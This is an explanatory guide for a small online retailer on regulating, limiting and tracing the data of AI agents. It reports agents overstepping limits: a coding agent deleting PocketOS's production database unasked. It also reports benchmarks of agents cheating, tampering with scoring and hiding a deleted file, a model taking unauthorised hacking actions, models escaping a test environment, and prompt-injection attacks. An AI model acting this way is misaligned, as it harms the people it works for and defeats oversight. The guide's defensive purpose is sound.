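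Customers would feel an order more if the FTC concluded that a provider had supervised the use of its agents badly, a subject it asked OpenAI about in 2023. What a provider would then require of them is a matter of inference, but there are some grounds for expecting:

- Identity checks. The data broker ChoicePoint sold personal records to identity thieves who posed as businesses. Under a 2006 settlement with the FTC, it had to verify the businesses that bought consumer reports, visit some of their premises and audit how they used the reports. That case rested partly on a credit reporting statute that already limited who could buy the reports. No such statute covers AI models in general.
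- Logs of what an agent did and who instructed it. Zweifel-Keegan argues that Ferguson's insistence that "audit trails tell the real story" already creates a de facto federal standard for businesses. The speech is not law, but a provider under an order would have its own reasons to want such logs.
- Limits on use, such as a rule that a person must approve every payment. This would hurt the retailer most, because its agent exists to issue small refunds without an employee.

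Providers can add controls without being ordered to. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic introduced for business customers in September 2026. It combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs after answering. So if the retailer receives a new condition next spring, the FTC may not be the reason.

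An order would also take time. The FTC confirmed its Facebook investigation in March 2018, and developers did not see the new form until mid-2020. The retailer has no reason to redesign its agent now for terms that do not exist yet.

### What the White House expects of the providers

On 9 October 2026, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. The task force is named after "super intelligence", or SI, the administration's name for AI. Anthropic had just reported that a model being tested had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public web form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) contains the task force's full statement.

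The task force's leaders wrote that the process "is not optional", but they cited no statute and, as Curi and colleagues note, did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report. The providers will probably comply with a demand from such powerful officials, but a court would need a legal basis other than the demand itself to punish a refusal.

The statement addresses "SI companies", which it does not define, and concerns incidents involving "their models". It does not mention the companies' customers. The retailer has no model of its own. It is more likely to benefit from the instruction than to be subject to it, because the task force told Anthropic to be open with affected organisations and offer them help. If a provider's test agent broke into the retailer's database, the retailer could cite the statement when asking for an explanation, but the statement would not give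 it grounds to sue.

More duties may follow. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI. The window closes in mid-February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability". The White House says the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

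*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, one of the force's vice chairs, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, and many people try them on chatbots that deployers run. A provider that had to report jailbreaks might therefore ask its customers to pass on any they find. This is an inference, as no provider has announced such a requirement.

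The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It commits companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, to four layers of control:

- internal controls on what models can do, including controls to stop them from getting into technical systems in unintended ways;
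- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

The accord mentions customers only as people whose trust the companies hope to earn. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the passage, in which the signatories say every company is responsible for developing its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The four layers assign customers no duties. A retailer's lawyer could misread the word "deploying", which here describes companies that release their own frontier models.

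The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the White House announced some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim to" hold the first board committee review by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Neither the accord nor the announcement sets a date for the auditors to finish.

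The accord's measures are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements, although its text allows that Congress or regulators might eventually make them binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Signing the accord also did not prevent an FTC investigation, news of which came one day after the ceremony, according to *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026).

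The FTC might still be able to enforce the accord by treating it as a promise to the public, and Zweifel-Keegan thinks it can. The agency did something similar with Safe Harbor, a former programme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Joining was voluntary, but a company that publicly claimed to follow the programme's rules and did not could face a deception case under Section 5. The FTC brought such a charge against Google in 2011.

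If OpenAI told business buyers in January that an outside auditor was checking its controls when it had not hired one, the FTC could pursue that like any other false claim. Many of the other commitments would be hard to enforce. A company that promised to "aim" for a meeting has not clearly lied if the meeting slips to February, and a missed deadline isn't deceptive by itself if the company meant to keep it. Each company can also decide what its minimum standards contain.

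The retailer made none of these promises, so the FTC could not hold it to them, but the promises may still affect how its agent works. For example, a provider that tightens its controls on unintended access could stop agents from opening websites that the customer has not approved in advance. If the retailer's agent checks parcels on a courier's public tracking page, an engineer would then have to add that page to the list of approved sites.

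### Laws that apply to deployers directly

Colorado, California and the European Union have each adopted duties for businesses that use AI to make important decisions about people. The dates have moved so often that older guides are unreliable. Colorado passed its AI Act in 2024, postponed its start from February to June 2026, and replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower statute, SB 26-189. The same month, EU legislators agreed to delay the main duties for such businesses by 16 months. California's regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

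| Law | Decisions covered | Main duties of a deployer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Decisions that AI materially influences in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services | Tell people beforehand; explain an adverse decision within 30 days; offer correction of wrong data and human review | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations on automated decisions | Decisions that technology makes with little or no human involvement in finance, housing, education, employment or health care | Tell people beforehand; let them opt out, with exceptions; explain the decision on request | 1 January 2027 |
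| EU AI Act, Article 26 | "High-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life or health insurance | Follow the supplier's instructions; assign competent human oversight; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months | 2 December 2027 for the uses named here |

The retailer's support agent most likely falls outside all three, because a $200 refund for a broken kettle is not a decision about anyone's job, home, credit or health care. This is so even though the agent decides on refunds without an employee, which is the kind of automation California's regulations describe. Closing an account over suspected refund fraud would probably fall outside all three too, although Section 5 would still apply.

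A small change to the agent could alter that answer. If the retailer let the agent decide which shoppers may pay in instalments, the agent would be making credit decisions. California's definition of financial services includes instalment plans, Colorado's statute covers lending, and the EU treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. A retailer that used the same model to sort job applications would also have to check all three laws. The provider might not know about either change, so the retailer has to check the laws again whenever it gives the agent a new task.

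Whether California's privacy law applies also depends partly on a business's size. It covers businesses that have annual revenue above about $26.6 million, that buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. With 40,000 customer records, the retailer is below the 100,000 threshold, but its revenue might bring it under the law.

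Article 26 is the clearest example of a law that turns a supplier's conditions into a customer's legal duty. If an application vendor sells a hiring tool with the instruction that a person must review every rejection, an employer in the EU that skips the review will be breaking the law once the article applies, and perhaps its contract too. American law has no general rule like this for AI agents. If OpenAI tells the retailer to review its refunds, the instruction is binding only to the extent that the contract makes it so.

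Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the same act has also required the supplier of a system that talks to people to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The act counts a business as the supplier if it builds a system, or has one built, and puts it into service under its own name. If the retailer built its support agent on Anthropic's model and offers it to shoppers in the EU, the retailer could have this duty itself, even though Article 26 does not apply to its refunds.

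The Trump administration wants to override many state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, but a president cannot repeal a state statute by order. The White House has also proposed that Congress override these laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed that plan as proposed but not enacted in a copy from 1 July 2026. A business covered by Colorado's or California's rules should prepare for 1 January unless Congress or a court acts first.

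### Two mistakes to look for in a compliance list

A retailer's manager who reads about the accord might add "hire external AI auditor by 31 December" to the company's compliance list as a legal deadline. That deadline applies to six AI companies, which accepted it voluntarily. The mistake is easy to spot because the entry cites a news story or a White House statement instead of a statute, regulation, order or contract. The retailer might also claim on its website that its assistant "complies with the White House Accord". This would mislead shoppers, because the retailer never signed the accord and has no frontier model to control. If the provider later adds an audit requirement to its contract with the retailer, the retailer will owe that duty to the provider, and the list should cite the clause.

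The opposite mistake is to watch for new laws and overlook one that already applies. Since September 2025, Maine has prohibited businesses from using a chatbot in trade in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it isn't. Utah requires a business to disclose that a consumer is dealing with generative AI if the consumer clearly asks. Neither law depends on how important the decision is, so both can apply to routine conversations, such as one about buying a kettle.

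Suppose the retailer calls its agent Emma, gives it a photograph of a woman and lets it write "I'll just check with my colleague." The retailer's list has an entry for Colorado, correctly marked "not covered", but none for Maine or Utah. The help page explains that the assistant is an AI system, but shoppers who go straight to the chat never see that page. An employee can find the problem in a minute by opening the chat as a customer and asking whether Emma is a person.

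## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

The logins the retailer gives the agent determine what it can do with 40,000 customer records and a connection to the payment system. The retailer can change those logins this week, whatever the FTC, the provider or Congress does later. Telling shoppers that they are talking to an AI system may satisfy Maine's law, but it doesn't change what the agent can do.

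### An inventory of agents

The work starts with a list, because a business cannot limit an agent it doesn't know about. The retailer's manager expects the list to have one entry and ends up with three:

| | Support agent | Coding agent | Assistant in the email marketing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Customer service manager | Engineer | Nobody yet |
| Model | The provider's commercial model | Whichever model the engineer selects in the coding tool | Unknown; ask the vendor |
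| Credentials | Logins to the customer database and payment system | Anything stored on the engineer's laptop | A token for the customer list |
| Data | 40,000 customer records | Website code, and perhaps live data | Names, email addresses, past purchases |
| Possible actions | Answer shoppers, issue refunds of up to $200 | Edit code, run commands | Write and send campaigns |
| Irreversible actions | Sending messages, paying refunds | Deleting data that has no separate backup | Sending emails |

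The last row needs the most thought. The retailer can reopen an account that an agent closed by mistake, but it cannot recall an email, and it has to ask the customer to return a mistaken refund. Even read-only access can have permanent effects, because once the agent has shown one customer's address to another, the retailer cannot take it back.

The email assistant arrived in a routine update to software that the retailer had bought years earlier. Nobody chose a model or signed an AI contract, so nobody thought of it as an agent. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, announced its first list of agent risks. In the announcement, Keren Katz, one of the project's leaders, warned that companies were already exposed to attacks on agents, "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments". Katz also works for a security company, but the retailer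 can easily check whether the warning applies to it. The settings pages of its database, email and payment accounts usually list every outside program that has access. Expense records and vendors' update notes will turn up most of the rest.

The list should also show whose login each agent uses. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or another system, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what. If the coding agent uses the engineer's login, it can delete whatever the engineer can delete, and the logs will show the engineer's name.

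### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a car rental software company, in nine seconds. Founder Jer Crane posted the company's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a day later, while the data was still missing.

The agent, a coding tool called Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Though nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, roughly equivalent to a disk, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. It did this with a single command, using a stray token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. The volume held the live data that rental businesses relied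 on.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains and, Crane says, had no idea that it could also delete volumes. Deleting the volume also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, and the newest backup it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

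Railway later recovered all of the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not customers set up their own. The two companies disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one restricted to a single project. PocketOS's token was the broadest kind, which Abdelwahab concedes was the easiest to create by accident. If Railway is right, PocketOS could have limited the damage by using a narrower token, but only if it had noticed an option that Railway had not made obvious.

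Railway let customers who deleted a volume through its website reverse the deletion within 48 hours. That safeguard would have helped, but the agent used Railway's API, where deletion was immediate. Another customer had lost a volume through the API on 13 April, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to the API.

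When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a model generated the list in answer to a question, and it may not describe what caused the deletion. The list does show how written rules can leave gaps. One of the rules it quoted banned destructive commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it, although its purpose plainly did. The agent also broke a rule against guessing, which applied directly.

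### Instructions and permissions

PocketOS had told the agent what not to do, but the token still allowed the agent to do it. According to Brinsa, access usually determines how much damage is possible. Instructions affect how often an agent attempts something harmful. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a set of hacking exercises and found that strict written warnings cut cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more after a warning.

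Permissions are too crude to replace instructions. The retailer's payment system can check that a refund is no more than $200, but not whether the kettle is really broken, so only the instructions can specify which customers qualify. The retailer should assume that the agent will sometimes break each instruction, and ask what the agent's credentials would let it do when that happens.

### Prompt injection

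An agent may also depart from its instructions because somebody else has given it new ones, which is called prompt injection. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish one from the other. The retailer's support agent reads shoppers' messages, the files they attach and a courier's tracking page, so anyone who can write in one of those places can try to direct it.

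An agent is most exposed to data theft if it can see private data, read text from outsiders and send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker can write text that instructs the agent to send them the private data. Removing any one of these abilities blocks this kind of theft.

The retailer's agent has all three. It has to read shoppers' messages to do its job, but the retailer can limit the other two. If the agent can open only the signed-in customer's orders and reply only in that customer's chat window, an attacker whose injection succeeds can steal little and can't send it anywhere else. The engineer should count web access as an outgoing channel too, because requesting a page sends information to whoever runs the site. These limits don't protect refunds, because a shopper can talk the agent into an undeserved $200 without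 using anyone's data.

OWASP (2026) still ranks prompt injection first among the main risks in applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that recorded incidents are limited. Businesses may be missing attacks, since an agent that leaks data can appear to be working normally, or few agents may have been worth attacking so far. OWASP (2025) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant that let hidden text extract data without the user noticing. Researchers found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected.

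Tests show more clearly that attacks can work. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, ran a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least some of the time, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News* in March 2026. Contestants averaged almost 600 attempts each, far more than an ordinary shopper would make. But a public chat window is free to use, and a thief who expects to get 40,000 customer records might try just as many times.

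### When a vendor holds the credentials

The retailer's email marketing vendor holds a token for the retailer's customer list, so a break-in at the vendor could expose those customers. This happened in August 2025 to customers of Salesloft, which sells Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies put on their websites. Drift held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts, where businesses store client records and support cases.

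From 8 to at least 18 August, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from those accounts, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google and its security firm Mandiant. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens. The attack did not depend on a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, and nothing in Google's report suggests that the thieves had to trick the chatbot. CPO Magazine reports that up to 700 customers were affected.

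Customers learned the extent of the breach slowly. On 20 August Salesloft announced a security issue and asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security (2025) notes that the alert did not indicate that anyone had already stolen tokens. Google reported the thefts on 26 August, when Salesloft still believed that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also read email in a very small number of accounts and told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

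The retailer cannot secure its vendor's systems, but it can decide which data the vendor's token gives access to. The email assistant needs names, addresses and past purchases, but not support conversations, in which customers sometimes type passwords or card numbers. The retailer can also use the inventory to find which token to cancel when a vague alert arrives. Cancelling it would stop the marketing emails until someone reconnects the software, but that is a minor disruption if the alert turns out to be serious.

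### What tests and incident reports show

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest.

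Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, tampering with the scoring, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent freeing up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. That resembles what happened at PocketOS and is a good reason to check the tracker before choosing a model for a coding agent.

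Gray Swan's figures measure cheating, not harm to customers. If the retailer's agent handles 500 conversations a day, a rate of 0.8 per cent would not imply four harmed customers. Most shoppers' questions, such as when a parcel will arrive, give an agent little reason to cheat, and some cheating hurts nobody. An agent can also cause harm without cheating, by misreading the refund policy or obeying an injected instruction. How much harm follows depends on the agent's permissions, which differ between businesses.

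Small differences between models may also be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent too, but Faisal reports that its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

The same family of models can do worse on a different test. In September the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulated hacking exercises with GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that leads Gray Swan's ranking. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model took unauthorised actions more often than two older OpenAI models. The institute had switched off safeguards meant to block such actions, so the result is weak evidence of how a support agent would behave, but it is a reason not to treat one low score as a guarantee.

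Reliable counts of what agents do inside businesses are hard to find. The largest collection of reports here, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, contains 3,607 user complaints from public sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labelled 17.2 per cent of them as destructive actions and rated 3.4 per cent as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the incidents. The sites attract programmers, so shops and hospitals are probably underrepresented, and people rarely post about an agent that worked. The collection shows the kinds of failure that occur, but a business cannot use it to estimate its own risk.

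### Official guidance

US agencies have begun to publish advice on agents, none of it binding on the retailer. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal standards, intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten practices, starting with technical controls. It also advises checking and strengthening those controls before restarting an agent after an incident. The agencies wrote it mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say it "may also apply to deployers" of such agents. The retailer's coding agent fits that description better than its support agent, which answers one short question at a time.

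Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft from the standards agency NIST, catalogues attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce them. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December (NIST, 2026), so a vendor that advertises compliance with it today is referring to an unfinished document.

The most useful principle for the retailer is OWASP's "least agency", which TechRepublic summarizes as giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for a safe, limited task. This goes further than the older rule of giving software as little access as possible. An agent might have only the access it needs to the payment system and still have too much freedom if nobody checks what it pays out.

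### Narrowing the agent's credentials

The support agent's login to the customer database is the retailer's most urgent problem because it opens every record. The engineer can replace it with a small program that sits between the agent and the database. When a shopper signs in, the website passes the shopper's identity to this program, which returns only that person's orders. The agent never supplies the customer number, so neither a mistake nor an injected instruction can make it fetch someone else's record.

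This would take the engineer perhaps a few days, plus more work whenever the agent gets a new task. Shoppers who don't sign in will get less help. The protection can also fail without anyone noticing, because a credential may allow more than its name suggests, as PocketOS discovered. The engineer should try forbidden actions with each credential on a test system. The engineer should also search the company's files for old tokens, because an agent with limited access can still use a powerful token that someone left in a folder it can read.

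### What a daily refund limit saves

The retailer's payment system already rejects any single refund above $200, but it doesn't limit how many the agent can issue. Suppose an employee updates the refund policy at eight in the evening, and an error in the new text leads the agent to approve claims that don't qualify. It issues 50 wrong refunds an hour at $200 each. Nobody checks its work at night, so this continues for 12 hours:

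50 × 12 × $200 = $120,000

The retailer has lost as much as it pays its AI provider in 20 months, and every refund was within the $200 limit.

With a limit of $2,000 a day, the payment system would refuse the eleventh refund, about 12 minutes after the trouble began, and the loss would stop at $2,000. The limit needs to cover any 24-hour period, because if it resets at midnight, the agent can pay out another $2,000 before morning. It also needs to be in the payment system or in a program the agent cannot change, because a limit written only in the agent's instructions would depend on the same model that is making the mistake.

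A limit will sometimes delay refunds to honest customers. Suppose the agent normally issues 30 refunds a day averaging $40, or $1,200 in total. If a batch of kettles turns out to be faulty and 80 customers claim $40 each, the agent will reach the limit after 50 refunds, and the other 30 customers will have to wait for an employee. The retailer can raise the limit for the day, as long as a person does it.

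Small, repeated losses can also stay under a daily limit. On a normal day, $800 of wrong refunds would fit under it alongside the genuine ones, and at that rate the losses would reach $24,000 in 30 days. Someone still has to check a sample of refunds against their orders every week.

### Human approval

The retailer could instead require an employee to approve each refund. At two minutes each, 30 refunds would take an hour of staff time a day, and customers who write in the evening would wait until morning. That would remove much of the reason for having the agent. Requiring approval only for refunds above $100 would take far less staff time, and it would have held back all the $200 payments in the overnight example.

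Approval would work only if the approver paid attention. An employee who arrives to find 600 requests may well check the first 20, find them reasonable, and approve the rest together. OWASP's list of risks includes this kind of excessive trust in agents. The retailer can reduce the risk by showing the approver the order and the customer's own message, not just the agent's summary, and by pausing the agent when the queue grows unusually long.

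The agent must also not be able to give the approval itself. Crane suggests confirming destructive actions by text message or email. That works as long as the agent cannot access the phone or inbox that receives the request, but a coding agent on an engineer's laptop might well have access to the engineer's email.

### Test systems and backups

A separate test system lets the retailer try a new refund policy on invented customers, with a payment account that moves no real money. If the employee had tested the new text there, the error might have been caught before any shopper saw it. Someone has to keep the test system up to date, and it will never include every strange message that real shoppers write. It also has to be fully isolated. PocketOS's agent was working in staging but could read a token for the live system, and OpenAI's models escaped a supposedly closed test environment before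 they broke into Hugging Face.

Backups are the last protection for data, so they need to be out of the agent's reach. If the login that can delete the customer database can also delete its backups, one bad command can remove both. The retailer should keep a copy with a different company or under a different account, with credentials that no agent can read. Storage for 40,000 customer records costs little. The larger expense is staff time, because someone has to restore a copy every few months to check that the backup works and see how old it is.

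A delay before deletion gives similar protection but can be a nuisance. In the support thread *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer could not set up a service again because a volume awaiting deletion was still taking up space, and Railway gave customers no way to skip the 48-hour wait. For a business whose agents can delete data, an occasional two-day wait is much less disruptive than rebuilding three months of orders from emails.

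## Tracing where the business's data goes

A narrower login limits which customer records the agent can open, but the records it opens are still sent to the provider, because the model runs on the provider's computers. Other companies may also keep copies, for different lengths of time. The retailer has to know which companies these are before it can tell customers accurately what happens to their data, or judge what a regulator, a court or a thief could find at the provider.

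### One complaint, step by step

A customer signs in, writes that a new kettle leaks, and attaches a photo. The retailer's server saves the message in a chat log, adds the agent's instructions, and sends everything to the provider as a prompt.

The model cannot open the customer database itself, so it responds with a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch this customer's recent orders". The retailer's software runs the lookup and sends back a result that includes the customer's name, address and purchases. A second tool call checks the courier's tracking page, and a third issues a $40 refund. Then the model writes its reply.

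That makes four requests to the provider. A model can't access earlier requests, so the software usually resends the whole conversation each time, and the provider receives the address three times. The agent doesn't need the address to refund a kettle. If the engineer changes the lookup to return only the product, price, order date and tracking number, the provider won't get the address from the database.

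| What is copied | Who holds it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log and photo | The retailer, or the vendor of its chat software | Until the retailer deletes them |
| Prompts, fetched records and replies | The provider | Commonly up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Refund details | The payment company | Often years, under its own legal duties |
| Tracking number | The courier | The courier's own policy |
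| Error reports and usage statistics | Any monitoring or analytics company the engineer has connected | That service's settings |

The provider holds only what the agent has sent it, not all 40,000 records. If the agent handles 500 conversations a day and the provider stores each one for 30 days, the provider would hold about 15,000 conversations at any time.

A cloud company can replace the provider in the table. If the retailer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data and its retention rules apply. If the retailer uses Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic processes the data, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. An application vendor adds another copy of the data, and the retailer then depends on the vendor's contract with the provider. Under *Addendum Claude*, the vendor BRYTER remains liable to its customers if Anthropic fails to meet its data protection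 duties. The retailer should ask its own vendors for the same commitment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Neither company trains its models on business customers' data by default. OpenAI has followed this rule for its API since 1 March 2023, with an exception for customers who opt in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training on business customers' data. A provider may still store conversations it doesn't train on.

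According to OpenAI's developer documentation in early November 2026, the company normally keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days. These logs can contain prompts and replies. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it or if that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people, and it sets no maximum for such cases. Its Responses API, a common way to build agents, also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the engineer turns storage off.

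Anthropic's pages are harder to reconcile. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the limit for deleting API inputs and outputs. In early December 2026, the developer documentation said that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except with certain advanced models. Both can be true if Anthropic often deletes the data immediately, but the retailer should plan for 30 days unless its contract is clearer.

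If automated systems flag a conversation as breaking Anthropic's usage policy, Anthropic may keep the conversation for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. An ordinary product complaint is unlikely to trigger this, but a customer who pastes in a prompt injection might. Anthropic also keeps feedback for five years, so an employee who attaches a customer's conversation to a bug report creates a copy that lasts much longer.

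### Where zero data retention stops

Zero data retention avoids the usual 30 days of storage, but businesses have to ask for it. OpenAI requires prior approval and Anthropic directs customers to its sales team, so a retailer paying $72,000 a year can't assume it will qualify.

The arrangement also leaves out many features that an engineer might use to build an agent:

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
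|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Kept until deleted or expired | Kept until deleted or expired |
| Batches of requests for later processing | Kept until deleted | Kept for 29 days |
| Agent sessions stored by the provider | Kept until deleted | Kept until deleted |
| Code run on the provider's servers | Kept until the temporary workspace expires or the customer deletes it | Kept for up to 30 days |

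Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block these features. An engineer who uploads a spreadsheet of refund claims may get a normal answer and no error message, while the spreadsheet stays on Anthropic's servers. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool also fall outside zero data retention, because they run code to filter the results, unless the engineer turns the filtering off. At either provider, data that an agent sends to an outside tool is subject to the tool owner's rules.

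Some exceptions apply whichever features a business uses. Anthropic may still keep flagged conversations for two years. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they are flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report such material.

Retention also depends on the model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them, including Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic says some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a log records each time they do.

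Large customers objected, especially banks and other regulated businesses, so Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account and review the alerts itself. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic promised to phase the system in from the autumn and to offer eligible customers temporary zero data retention on Fable models in the meantime. A small retailer may find the standard 30-day retention simpler, since the new system would require it to secure another store of customer conversations.

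OpenAI presented its own answer as a way to avoid such requirements. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed automated monitoring across related requests that does not show the content to OpenAI's staff. According to its documentation, however, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention on particular models from particular customers after written notice. If it does so to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its systems have flagged. A business that promises customers "our AI provider never stores your data" therefore depends on a setting that the provider can change.

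### Employees' personal accounts

If the agent passes a difficult complaint to an employee who pastes it into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account to draft a reply, the business terms no longer apply. OpenAI can train on consumer conversations unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a retention period of up to five years for Claude conversations if the user has allowed training.

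The retailer cannot see or delete that copy and may not know it exists. An account opened with a work email address is a partial exception, because Anthropic may link it to the employer's business account and let an administrator monitor it.

A ban on personal accounts will probably fail if employees have no approved alternative. A small team could use ChatGPT Business, whose data OpenAI doesn't train on by default. But OpenAI (2026) lists control over retention periods only for its Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans, so a team on the cheaper Business plan may be unable to choose how long OpenAI keeps its data.

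### Whether an FTC demand can reach customers' data

The October demands could reach some of the content of business customers' conversations, although no report says that they seek it. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about security incidents, and an incident file may contain the prompts, records or images involved. A civil investigative demand covers material that the recipient holds, even if it is about somebody else.

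Federal law may limit what the FTC can get this way. The Stored Communications Act generally requires a warrant before the government can make certain communications companies hand over message content, and the FTC, as a civil agency, cannot obtain one. It is unsettled how far the statute covers prompts held by an AI provider. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires "a valid warrant or equivalent" for user content and accepts a subpoena for other information, such as account details. The policy is written for requests about identified accounts, so it fits poorly with an investigation of OpenAI itself. Anthropic requires valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, and does not distinguish between content and other data in the same way.

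Anthropic makes the stronger promise to notify business customers. Its commercial terms treat their content as confidential. If the law compels disclosure, Anthropic must promptly notify the customer, unless expressly prohibited, and cooperate with the customer's efforts to prevent or narrow the disclosure. Anthropic also generally asks the government to approach the business customer first. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires OpenAI to tell a customer about a binding request for personal data from "a law enforcement authority", where the law allows. The FTC enforces the law, but lawyers could dispute whether that phrase covers a civil agency. OpenAI makes a clearer promise in its government request policy, which commits it to give notice before disclosure except in emergencies or where the law forbids it.

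The FTC does not have to notify the retailer. A demand normally doesn't forbid the provider from telling the retailer, although a court can order temporary secrecy in some cases. If the retailer bought its agent from an application vendor, the provider would notify the vendor, and the retailer would find out only if the vendor told it.

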